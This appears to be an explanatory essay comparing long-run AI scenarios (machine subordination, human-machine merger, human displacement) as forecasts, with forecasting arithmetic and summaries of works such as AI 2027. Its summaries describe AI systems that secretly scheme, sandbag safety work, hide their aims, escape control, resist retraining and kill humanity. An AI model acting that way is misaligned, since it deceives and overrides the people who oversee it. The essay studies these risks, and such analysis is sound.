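# Subordinate machines, human-machine merger or human displacement: comparing long-run AI scenarios as forecasts

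## Three endings, and what turns a scenario into a forecast

Long-run AI scenarios describe what happens to people once machines match or pass human ability at most kinds of thinking. Philosophers, computer scientists, forecasters and campaigners have written them, for horizons that run from a few years to several thousand. Many end in one of three ways: machines still serve people despite being far more capable, people and machines become one kind of being, or machines take control from people and perhaps drive them to extinction. Few authors use these categories for their own work, and readers can sort scenarios into them reliably only when they ask the same questions about every scenario, for the same date.

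### The questions and the answers

Three questions help describe the world on 31 December 2100. The first is whether machines exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. Many writers call a system that does so a *superintelligence*, while *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means the lower bar of matching people across most tasks. The second is who has the last word on major decisions, such as the use of force, the division of energy and land, or the creation of new minds. A group has the last word if it can stop or reverse a decision and nobody can overrule it. The third is whether the members of that group are people, machines or composites, which combine human and machine minds through brain implants, the gradual replacement of brain tissue, or *uploading*, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer.

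| Do machines exceed people at nearly all cognitive work? | Who has final authority? | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | People | Subordination |
| Yes or no | Composite beings | Merger |
| Yes or no | Machines, with people extinct, confined or powerless | Displacement |
| No | People | Remainder |
| Yes or no | Nobody, or people and machines who can block each other | Remainder |

The remainder covers every outcome outside the three endings, including a lasting plateau in AI, a ban that holds, and a collapse from some other cause.

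People's happiness does not affect how a scenario is classified. A population that lives comfortably under a machine government it cannot remove is a case of displacement, because the people have no power. Extinction alone does not make a scenario a case of displacement either. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), which maps outcomes as branches from a series of questions, includes a world that ends because an AI system does what its operator asks, for instance by speeding up laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen. No machine holds authority in that scenario, so it belongs in the remainder.

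The border between merger and displacement is partly philosophical. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) contrasts functionalists, who think a system made of any material can be conscious if its parts interact in the right way, with biological theorists, who think nothing nonbiological can be conscious. He leans towards functionalism. If the biological theorists are right, uploads would be unconscious machines, and some people would call a world ruled by them displacement. Uploads still count as composites here, because an observer in 2100 could trace where a mind came from far more easily than establish what, if anything, it feels.

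Authority is also harder to observe than capability. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes Futurama, a world where AI brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution but remains a tool, and Paperclipalypse, where AI systems wipe humanity out. The machines in Paperclipalypse may pass for docile tools until they are ready to act, so the two worlds look the same for a while. A record of people overruling machines that resisted would come closer to telling them apart than a count of obedient machines, which could be the same in both.

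### Why the date matters, and who "people" are

The endings can follow one another. Suppose that people command superior machines from 2050, that the people in command have merged with those machines by 2090, and that wholly artificial minds take over in 2130. A forecast of obedient machines is then right about 2060, a forecast of merger is right about 2100, and a forecast of displacement is right about 2150. Without dates, the three forecasts appear to contradict each other, and no evidence could settle which is right. Aaronson and Barak allow for such a sequence when they remark that humanity could shift from one of their worlds to another.

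The stages of a single ending also need separate dates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. On his account, people would live for years after losing control, so someone who waited for deaths before recording displacement would record it about a decade late.

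Subordination also covers very different distributions of power, since "humans in charge" could describe anything from eight billion people acting through their governments to five people in one building. Amadori and colleagues collect several warnings about concentrated control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls a few individuals in control of superhuman AI a contradiction of democracy, and Tom Davidson and co-authors describe how one person with exclusive access to millions of such systems could stage a coup without the cooperation of soldiers or officials. Borretti's map divides the scenarios in which AI systems reliably follow their operator's intent by how many superintelligences exist. If there is one, its operator runs a world state; if there are a few, power concentrates in a few hands; if there are many, their owners deter each other with threats.

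The same worry applies to the best-known recent story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* has two endings, one deliberately more hopeful than the other. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox summarise them as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. For somebody outside the ruling circle, the second might feel much like displacement. It still differs from displacement in a way that matters for forecasting, because the rulers are people. They can die, quarrel, be bribed or change their minds, and a forecaster can consult a long history of human rulers.

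### How others divide the same futures

Chalmers listed four options for people in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Integration is merger. Extinction, inferiority and some versions of isolation are different fates within displacement, and his list distinguishes them better than the threefold one does. Isolation falls in the remainder if machines and people live in separate worlds and neither can command the other. The list leaves out subordination, in which people stay in command, perhaps because Chalmers had just argued that people almost certainly could not confine a superintelligence that tried to escape.

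*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve outcomes in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Only one, the "enslaved god", is clearly subordination. Five are displacement, ranging from "conquerors", in which AI gets rid of people by means they do not understand, to a "benevolent dictator" whose rule most people approve of. Machines replace people in both "conquerors" and "descendants", but in "descendants" the people being replaced feel like proud parents. Tegmark thus separates whether machines rule from how they rule and how people feel about it. Three more outcomes (a surveillance state that bans the research, a return to pre-technological life, and self-destruction by other means) fit none of the three scenarios. The last three are hard to classify. Two are utopias that people share with cyborgs and uploads, and in the third, the "gatekeeper", a machine controls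 only whether any rival can be built. Tegmark drew more distinctions among machine rulers than among human ones, so the number of outcomes of each kind is no guide to how probable that kind is.

Peter Denning's *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, covers a merger of people and superintelligent machines, a utopia of pervasive automation, and an economy of autonomous AI agents. Denning thinks the first two are unlikely. His more useful idea is that machines could subjugate people without AGI. He borrows S. M. Sohn's ladder of automation, which runs from office assistants to AI-run government, and points to customer-service robots that permit no exceptions and workflow software that refuses service to anyone who breaks its rules. He argues that if this pattern extended up the ladder, uncaring systems would end up controlling whole populations. His examples from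 the lower rungs are familiar irritations, and they fall far short of proving his claim about the top one. But the possibility is coherent, and it is why the table allows displacement whichever way the question about capability is answered.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) takes a more technical approach and describes a similar case, the "ecosystem" scenario. No single agent can dominate, but many interdependent agents run so much of society that nobody can switch them off, just as nobody today could switch off the internet or the power grid. This counts as displacement if people can no longer overrule what the agents jointly do, and as part of the remainder if each side can still block the other.

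Amadori and colleagues classify beliefs, while the other authors classify outcomes. Under their *dominance doctrine*, whoever first builds superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the *extinction doctrine*, humanity loses control of it. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over much human work while states, markets and human participation in the economy survive. Believers in dominance and extinction largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators can keep control. The scheme isolates that disagreement clearly and splits subordination into rule by a single winner and something closer to ordinary politics, but it leaves out merger. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are blurry, and they quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in their accounts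 of all three. Two of the four authors give addresses at ControlAI, which campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and the paper closes with a call for international coordination.

### Scenario, forecast, recommendation, warning

A *scenario* is a connected account of how one possible future comes about. A *forecast* is a claim about the future with a date, a test for whether it came true, and a probability. A *recommendation* is a claim about what people ought to do, and a *warning* describes a bad outcome so that people can try to prevent it.

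Readers do not always take a scenario as the kind of claim its authors intended. *AI 2027* said that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aimed at predictive accuracy. In 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the plan under a headline about a "new warning". Each of these descriptions is partly right, because the recommendation rests on a conditional forecast that, in the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had done nothing. If real governments follow the advice, nobody will learn whether the 2030 date was right. Warnings have the same problem, since one that works will look false afterwards unless its authors stated the condition.

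Even a scenario that aims at accuracy is a poor guide to its authors' forecast. *AI 2027* later added a note that 2027 had been its authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 14% to 2029 and the other 51% to later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks it slightly more likely than not that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2029.

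Other authors do not claim to predict. Takahashi wants to find the points at which futures branch. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers its scenarios for stress-testing policy, which is the purpose of scenario planning. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, wants people to ask what they want to happen and then try to bring it about. Because these texts are not meant as forecasts, it is a mistake to score them for accuracy or to cite them as evidence that a future is likely.

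Turning Aaronson and Barak's five AI worlds into a forecast requires probabilities, a date and a way to judge the outcome. Their essay assigns no probabilities. *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a website that gathers forecasts from volunteers, gives a percentage for each world and a resolution date of 1 January 2050. The outcome may be hard to judge, because Aaronson and Barak concede that the same future might be "Futurama" to some people and "AI-Dystopia" to others, so people may still disagree in 2050 about which world came to pass. *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money, will be resolved according to the moderators' opinions in 2150. One copy of the Manifold question shows 38% for "Singularia", where AIs rule as benevolent gods, against 20% in a mid-2025 copy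 of the Metaculus question. The gap need not reflect a disagreement, since the two questions resolve a century apart.

The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini complains that confident people prefer claims nobody can refute, such as that AI can never reason, and avoid testable ones, such as that it will never beat a human at Go. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives an 85% chance that a frontier AI system will score above 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, by the end of August 2026. That forecast has a probability, a measurable result and a deadline. Nobody has written a comparable test for "final authority".

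### The arithmetic of forecasts

A *conjunction* is a claim that several things all happen, and it can never be more probable than the least probable of them. On a pair of Metaculus questions, forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity. Provided both questions mean the same thing by an AI catastrophe, the chance that a global catastrophe would be caused by AI and kill that many people is 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5%. If the chance of any global catastrophe were one in three, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of the whole sequence would be 2.5%. The probability of a long scenario falls in the same way: ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, have about a 35% chance of all happening. The ending may still be likely if several routes lead to it.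 Five routes with a 7% chance each also add up to 35%, provided no two can happen together.

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. If 3 of 20 comparable treaties broke down within ten years, 15% is a sensible starting point for the next one. With AI, the class is hard to choose, and the choice largely determines the forecast. Aaronson and Barak compare their disappointing world to nuclear power, their moderate ones to the industrial revolution and their fatal one to the meeting of *Homo sapiens* with the Neanderthals.

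*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty events, about ten should happen. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Nobody can check calibration on the endings themselves, because there will be only one outcome in 2100 to compare with the forecasts. The best available substitute is the same forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, but good calibration on those may not carry over to long-run ones.

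The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades single forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it fails. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and states 70%, she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average; if she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.25. Khoja's 85% scores about 0.02 if the claim came true and about 0.72 if it did not.

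A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a piece of evidence under one account divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so the ratio measures how far the evidence should move someone between the two accounts. In an illustrative case, someone who considers only displacement and subordination puts the odds at 1 to 2, or 33% for displacement. AI test scores then jump again. If she had thought this 90% likely under displacement and 80% likely under subordination, the ratio is 1.125 and her 33% becomes 36%. Had the jump been four times as likely under displacement as under subordination, she would have gone to 67%. Because both scenarios involve superior machines, evidence that machines are improving does little to show which is more likely.

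## How the three kinds of story are constructed

Stories of subordination and stories of displacement can begin with the same superior machines but differ in the steps that lead from there to the ending. Stories of all three kinds can be compared by their premise about what machines can do, the force that drives events, the turning point after which the ending becomes hard to avoid, the end state, and whatever the author leaves unexplained.

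### Subordination: machines that obey

Isaac Asimov gave obedient machines their best-known early form. In "Runaround" (1942), he set out three laws that engineers build into every robot. A robot must not injure a person or let a person come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Asimov assumes that engineers can write such rules and that robots will follow them. Problems arise when the rules conflict. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy have come to apply the ban on harm to humanity as a whole, and they arrange small career setbacks for people who campaign against them. They do this without orders, and no one can reverse their decisions. Asimov had therefore already described how machines could stop being subordinate without rebelling, since a duty to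 prevent harm gives them a reason to overrule people.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* starts from far more capable machines. He imagines an AI model that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sets aside the question of when such a system will arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years after it does.

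Faster research drives Amodei's story. He borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input does little when another is scarce, as extra pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. More intelligence is limited in the same way because cells grow at their own pace, physicists lack data from bigger accelerators, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore expects neither a transformation within days nor very little benefit from superior intelligence. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, and some came long after they were possible. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to repurpose it for gene editing. Amodei concludes that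 more talent could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more, and he expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

The story has no turning point, because the decisive event, the alignment of AI, happens before it begins. Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that discussing an unaligned one would mean returning to risks, which he leaves for elsewhere. He acknowledges that the essay describes a world in which everything goes right. It is a conditional claim about what obedient machines could do for people, and he gives no reason to expect obedience. In January 2026 he published a sequel about the risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he thinks governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong, though he still calls himself optimistic that people will come through.

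The essay's end state is also less settled than its reputation suggests. Towards the close, Amodei concedes that the present economy would stop making sense once AI did everything better and more cheaply. He suggests it might be replaced by an economy of AI systems that give people resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding, with those judgements ultimately derived from human values. People might live very well in that economy, but whether they were still in charge would depend on whether they could overturn the systems' allocation, which Amodei does not address.

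Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject Amodei's premise and so forecast that people will stay in charge. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of a method from the later stages of turning it into products, getting organisations to use them and rearranging work around them. The later stages take decades, they argue, because institutions change at a human pace. They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale with superintelligence far above us. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people with good tools, including AI, have a great deal of it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

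Narayanan and Kapoor's account has no turning point either, but for a different reason. They expect continuous adjustment, with no moment when control is at stake. Their account is weakest in explaining why a company under competitive pressure would keep paying people to check machines. They answer that poorly controlled systems make too many expensive mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can deal with the exceptions. This answer depends on the checkers being able to recognise mistakes.

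By the definitions used here, the world of "AI as Normal Technology" belongs to the remainder, although writers often pair the two texts as the hopeful and the sober version of human control. It belongs there because its machines never exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. If that premise proved false, readers would learn nothing from Narayanan and Kapoor about whether far superior machines would obey.

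### Merger: the machine as part of the person

The English novelist Samuel Butler proposed in an 1865 essay, "Lucubratio Ebria", that machines are extra limbs, which need not enter the body. On this view, someone with a spade has a longer arm, and someone rich enough to travel by steamship is a more highly organised creature than someone who isn't. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal described a merger that does alter the body. Surgeons move ageing people's brains into cylinders, wire them to mechanical senses and limbs, and eventually link them to one another to form compound minds. Bernal also noticed that many people might refuse. For them, merger would look much like displacement, because he suggested they could end up living on Earth in something like a zoo, so well managed that they would not know it was one.

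In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described step by step how a human mind could be transferred to a computer. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain, and writes a program that behaves as the layer does. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and program. When he can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. Moravec chose this procedure because the patient could not identify any layer whose removal killed him.

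Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, gave merger a political motive in "The Merge", a 2017 blog post. He argued that the merger had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social-media feeds affect how they feel. The next stage, he wrote, could involve electrodes in the brain or merely a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought two intelligent species that both wanted control would come into conflict, so joining the machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for. Altman starts from the same fear as displacement stories but proposes merger as a way to avoid that outcome. However, his definition of merger is loose enough to include dependence on a phone, which gives people no share in final authority over anything.

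Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and engineer, wrote the fullest version of the merger story in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He assumes that computing improves exponentially and that medicine, brain scanning and miniature machines improve with it. In both books he predicts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. The turning point comes in the 2030s, when microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers elsewhere. People then think partly with hardware that keeps improving, and by 2045, the date Kurzweil calls the Singularity, the nonbiological part of their intelligence far exceeds the biological part.

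In both books, Kurzweil forecasts that humans will merge with machines. Denning, in *Three AI Futures*, says instead that Kurzweil changed his mind: superintelligent machines replace humanity in the first book, and the second makes the idea more appealing by turning replacement into merger. But in 2005 Kurzweil had already divided the history of the universe into six epochs and defined the fifth, which the Singularity begins, as the merger of technology with human intelligence. He wrote that no distinction between human and machine would remain afterwards. Even Denning's summary of the earlier book includes the robots in the bloodstream that make the merger possible. The later book has a blunter subtitle, *When We Merge with AI*, and much more recent evidence, but the same ending. Denning could reply that a mind whose biological part has shrunk to almost nothing has effectively been replaced.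 That is a serious objection to Kurzweil's end state, and it applies equally to both books.

Kurzweil argues that a person is a pattern that persists while its material changes, so a machine that grows out of a human mind is still human. This addresses identity but doesn't explain who holds authority. If most of someone's thinking runs on rented computers, the owner of those computers can slow it down, edit it or switch it off. A population of human-machine composites in that position would fit Kurzweil's description, but someone else would have final authority over them.

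### Displacement: sudden and gradual

Two years before his essay on limbs, Butler had published the opposite view. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he argued that machines were evolving faster than animals and that people were breeding their own successors by tending and improving machines. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought they might well be happier, since owners look after their animals, but he ended the letter by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. In his account, the driving force is evolution, with people selecting machines for convenience, and he can't find a turning point because each improvement is useful to somebody.

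The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a faster mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Amodei's essay describes a world where this condition is met, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one where it isn't.

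In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the output looks right, rather than writing the behaviour themselves, so the resulting system may have drives nobody intended. Almost any drive is easier to satisfy with more energy and material, including what people need. The turning point comes when a system can win a conflict with people, and a capable system would hide its aims until then. In the book's story, a fictional AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and engineers a plague. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as guesswork and only the ending as a prediction, just as a novice playing a far stronger chess program can predict the winner but not the moves. The argument depends on a gap between the last system that people can safely test and the first that could defeat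 them. A story cannot show how wide that gap is, or how much warning people would get before reaching it, because its plot is invented.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a conflict, a single leap in AI or a hostile machine. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over those roles, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve people. Losses of influence in one system spread to the others. For example, a government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who might want those companies regulated. People may not notice when they can no longer reverse the process.

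*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this into a chain of events. AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose economically viable jobs, and then they cannot afford what they need to survive. Because no single agent causes the loss, the remedies have to come late in the chain, in how society absorbs AI and provides for people's needs. The paper also describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Preventing that event could save the weakened society, but a steady slide into dependence involves no such event to prevent.

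*Gradual* stories also share a hidden premise, that technological progress continues uninterrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises this objection to the accounts of Kulveit and co-authors and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The disruption in these stories should affect AI development too. Mass unemployment could shrink the market that pays for new models, and angry voters could block data centres. If progress stalled halfway, the result might be a poorer and more unequal society in which people still held power. A gradual story that ends in displacement therefore needs to include a reason why AI companies keep going despite the disruption.

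Some writers welcome displacement. Moravec, in the same book that describes the transfer of a mind, regards intelligent robots as humanity's children and thinks people should bow out gracefully, as parents do. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that succession from people to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. Writers who want to prevent this outcome rely on much the same premises and turning points. The two groups disagree about what people ought to value, which no forecast can settle.

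### One story with two endings

By its own account, *AI 2027* was written one period at a time. The first section covered the period up to mid-2025, and each later section described what would happen next, until the story reached an ending. The draft was then scrapped and the process repeated many times. According to the *AI 2027* website, the scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material in a livelier style, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

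The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems increasingly do its research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better than any person at AI research and is secretly working to make its successor loyal to itself. The company's safety researchers have only circumstantial evidence. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception, and adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, which suggests that the unaltered copies were deliberately underperforming. In October someone leaks a memo by the researchers to the press. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

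*AI 2027* splits into two endings at a committee vote. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two of the ten members change sides. *AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear. But both are present in the other ending too, and Agent-4 is untrustworthy in each, so nothing the reader knows about the world before the vote explains the difference.

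| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4 | OpenBrain cuts the link between copies, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts them down |
| The economy in 2028 | Agent-5 handles the job losses so well that people are happy to lose their jobs | Safer-4, an obedient superintelligence, does the same |
| US–China treaty | In 2029 the two sides' AIs propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves them | In 2028 the two sides' AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce a deal, and Safer-4 tells the White House what it contains |
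| 2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | A bloodless coup leads to elections in China, and a world government forms under American control |

The two worlds would look alike to somebody watching the news in 2028. In both, growth is spectacular, new medicines arrive weekly and AI systems give excellent advice. But "AI 2027" places the loss of control in the race ending at about December 2027, two and a half years before it kills anyone.

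The vote does much less to secure the good ending than its place in the story suggests, because five other steps also have to happen. Agent-4, which already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, has to let the committee cut its communications. Its discoveries have to be simple enough for human experts to follow. Within about three months of the vote, researchers who read a weaker model's written reasoning have to find a training method that produces the right goals. The president has to merge the leading American AI projects, which gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power. Finally, nobody on the committee must use the machines to seize power before the treaty. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it (an illustrative figure), all five would happen about 17% of the time. The race ending also depends on a series of steps, including an agreement between two hostile AIs to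 cooperate.

The AI Futures Project also wrote the two endings of *AI 2027* in different ways. For the race ending, it asked what would happen next. For the slowdown, it looked for the most likely route from the same point to a world where people stay in control, and it admits that this was harder because the starting position was so bad. The second method can show that such a route exists, but not that events would tend to follow it, so the presence of two endings does not imply even odds. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called the race ending the only realistic path and said that the slowdown contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". MIRI has long held that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so his verdict is unsurprising, but he is right that many things must go well for the slowdown ending to happen.

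Timing is a further reason for caution. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that the group's exercises for outside players begin in April 2027 of the story because that is the last period that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. In some games the AI follows human intentions and in others it does not; a few escalate to a world war. The story branches six months after the games' starting point, so everything that distinguishes its endings falls in the part its authors were least confident about. They compare guessing a superior AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison to argue that the winner is nevertheless clear.

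AI Futures Project has since changed some of its premises. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It also revisits the assumption that OpenBrain simply discovers Agent-4's disloyalty and shuts it down.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses the same year-by-year form to recommend a policy and predict its effects. This approach comes from what the project calls scenario scrutiny, the idea that writing out in detail how a policy succeeds makes its gaps hard to ignore. The turning point is an agreement between the United States and China in 2029, whereas in *AI 2027* it depends on two committee members.

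Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes American leaders make only good decisions while everyone else acts from self-interest. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The group calculates that a cheater who hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and this sets the plan's deadline. Companies then raise the capability of their systems together under a common ceiling and pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the most gifted people. Safety at that stage depends on guarded data centres and constant monitoring, so the plan can work even if the AIs are not trustworthy. Billions of AIs spend the following years working on how to make their successors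 trustworthy. A payment to every citizen replaces lost wages, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033.

Politics is the least settled part of the plan. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a government frightened enough to make this deal would probably take over the AI companies, since that is simpler and voters dislike the companies anyway. The plan needs leaders who accept the plan's account of superintelligence but still leave the technology in private hands. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the world is on track for a "really scary status quo", with development packed into a single year rather than spread over perhaps a decade, as the plan proposes.

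The end state begins around 2040, when people, now very sure that the AIs are aligned, hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders still decide policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. People keep considerable power but no longer make the final decision on the use of force. By the test of who can overrule whom, this outcome falls in the remainder, among the worlds where people and machines can block each other.

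Even the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a less clear case of subordination than it seems. Consensus-1 must enforce the treaty even if humans later order it not to or try to retrain it, and the treaty gives part of the resources of space to DeepCent-2, an AI that doesn't care about people. The White House knowingly accepts these terms, and no human institution can revoke them afterward.

### Which ending deserves the word "optimistic"?

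Harms used "optimistic" to mean improbable rather than good, which is the usual sense. *AI 2027* calls its slowdown ending the more hopeful one in the usual sense, and its authors think most people would end up much better off than they expected in 2025. Alexander, a co-author, calls the default result of successful alignment "technofeudalism", because power would rest with a few dozen technology oligarchs and officials. Both judgements can be true, since the committee in the story could keep everyone comfortable while locking in its power indefinitely.

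Plan A responds to that danger by giving some authority to machines. Alexander reasons that once AIs are reliably aligned, the remaining threats come from people who launch coups or wars, so weapons are safer under the control of machines than of people. Denning, who expects AI-run government to end in subjugation, thinks machines cannot care about anyone. They disagree on a factual question, whether people could ever verify that a machine has their interests at heart. Even if Alexander were right, that would not satisfy someone who objects to any ruler that nobody can dismiss. Butler expressed this difficulty in 1863, when he conceded that people might be better off under the machines but still called for war on them.

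The case for human control has the same weakness, since a small group with obedient superintelligences would be no easier to remove from power. Either arrangement would be safer if the governed had a way to take power back, and an ending that includes one has a stronger claim to be called optimistic than an ending that relies on permanent goodwill from humans or machines. If the machines can suffer, a world in which billions of them work without pay or choice is also hard to call optimistic, however kindly it treats people. In the slowdown ending, people still have to decide together, among other things, what rights digital minds should have.

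## Theoretical arguments for each ending

Stories of displacement assume that capable machines would seek power, and stories of subordination assume that they would let people overrule them. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have tried to derive these assumptions, and claims about what would happen to wages and to human-machine composites, from more general premises. Their arguments don't depend on an invented plot, but the premises may not fit the machines that companies build, and most of the disagreement is about whether they do.

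### Goals and power

In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two claims that underlie many arguments for displacement. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary almost independently, so a very capable machine could pursue nearly any aim and need not care about people. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain subgoals help with nearly every final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation is one such subgoal. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Money, energy, computing power and information, all forms of power, would also help most agents.

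Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the other premises the argument needs. One is that developers would find it hard to be sure, before they deploy a machine, that training has removed any default tendency to seek power. Another is that a machine with superhuman abilities that sought power would be likely to get it at people's expense, or to harm people in the attempt. If all the premises hold, building such machines risks displacement even if nobody gives them a hostile goal. Tarsney defends only the claim about convergence and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

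Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave convergence a mathematical form. They model the world as a *Markov decision process*, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

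POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In their example, an agent chooses between shutdown, a left-hand room and a right-hand room. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two spots, but the agent can stay in only one. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand room has a power of about 0.58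 for a very patient agent.

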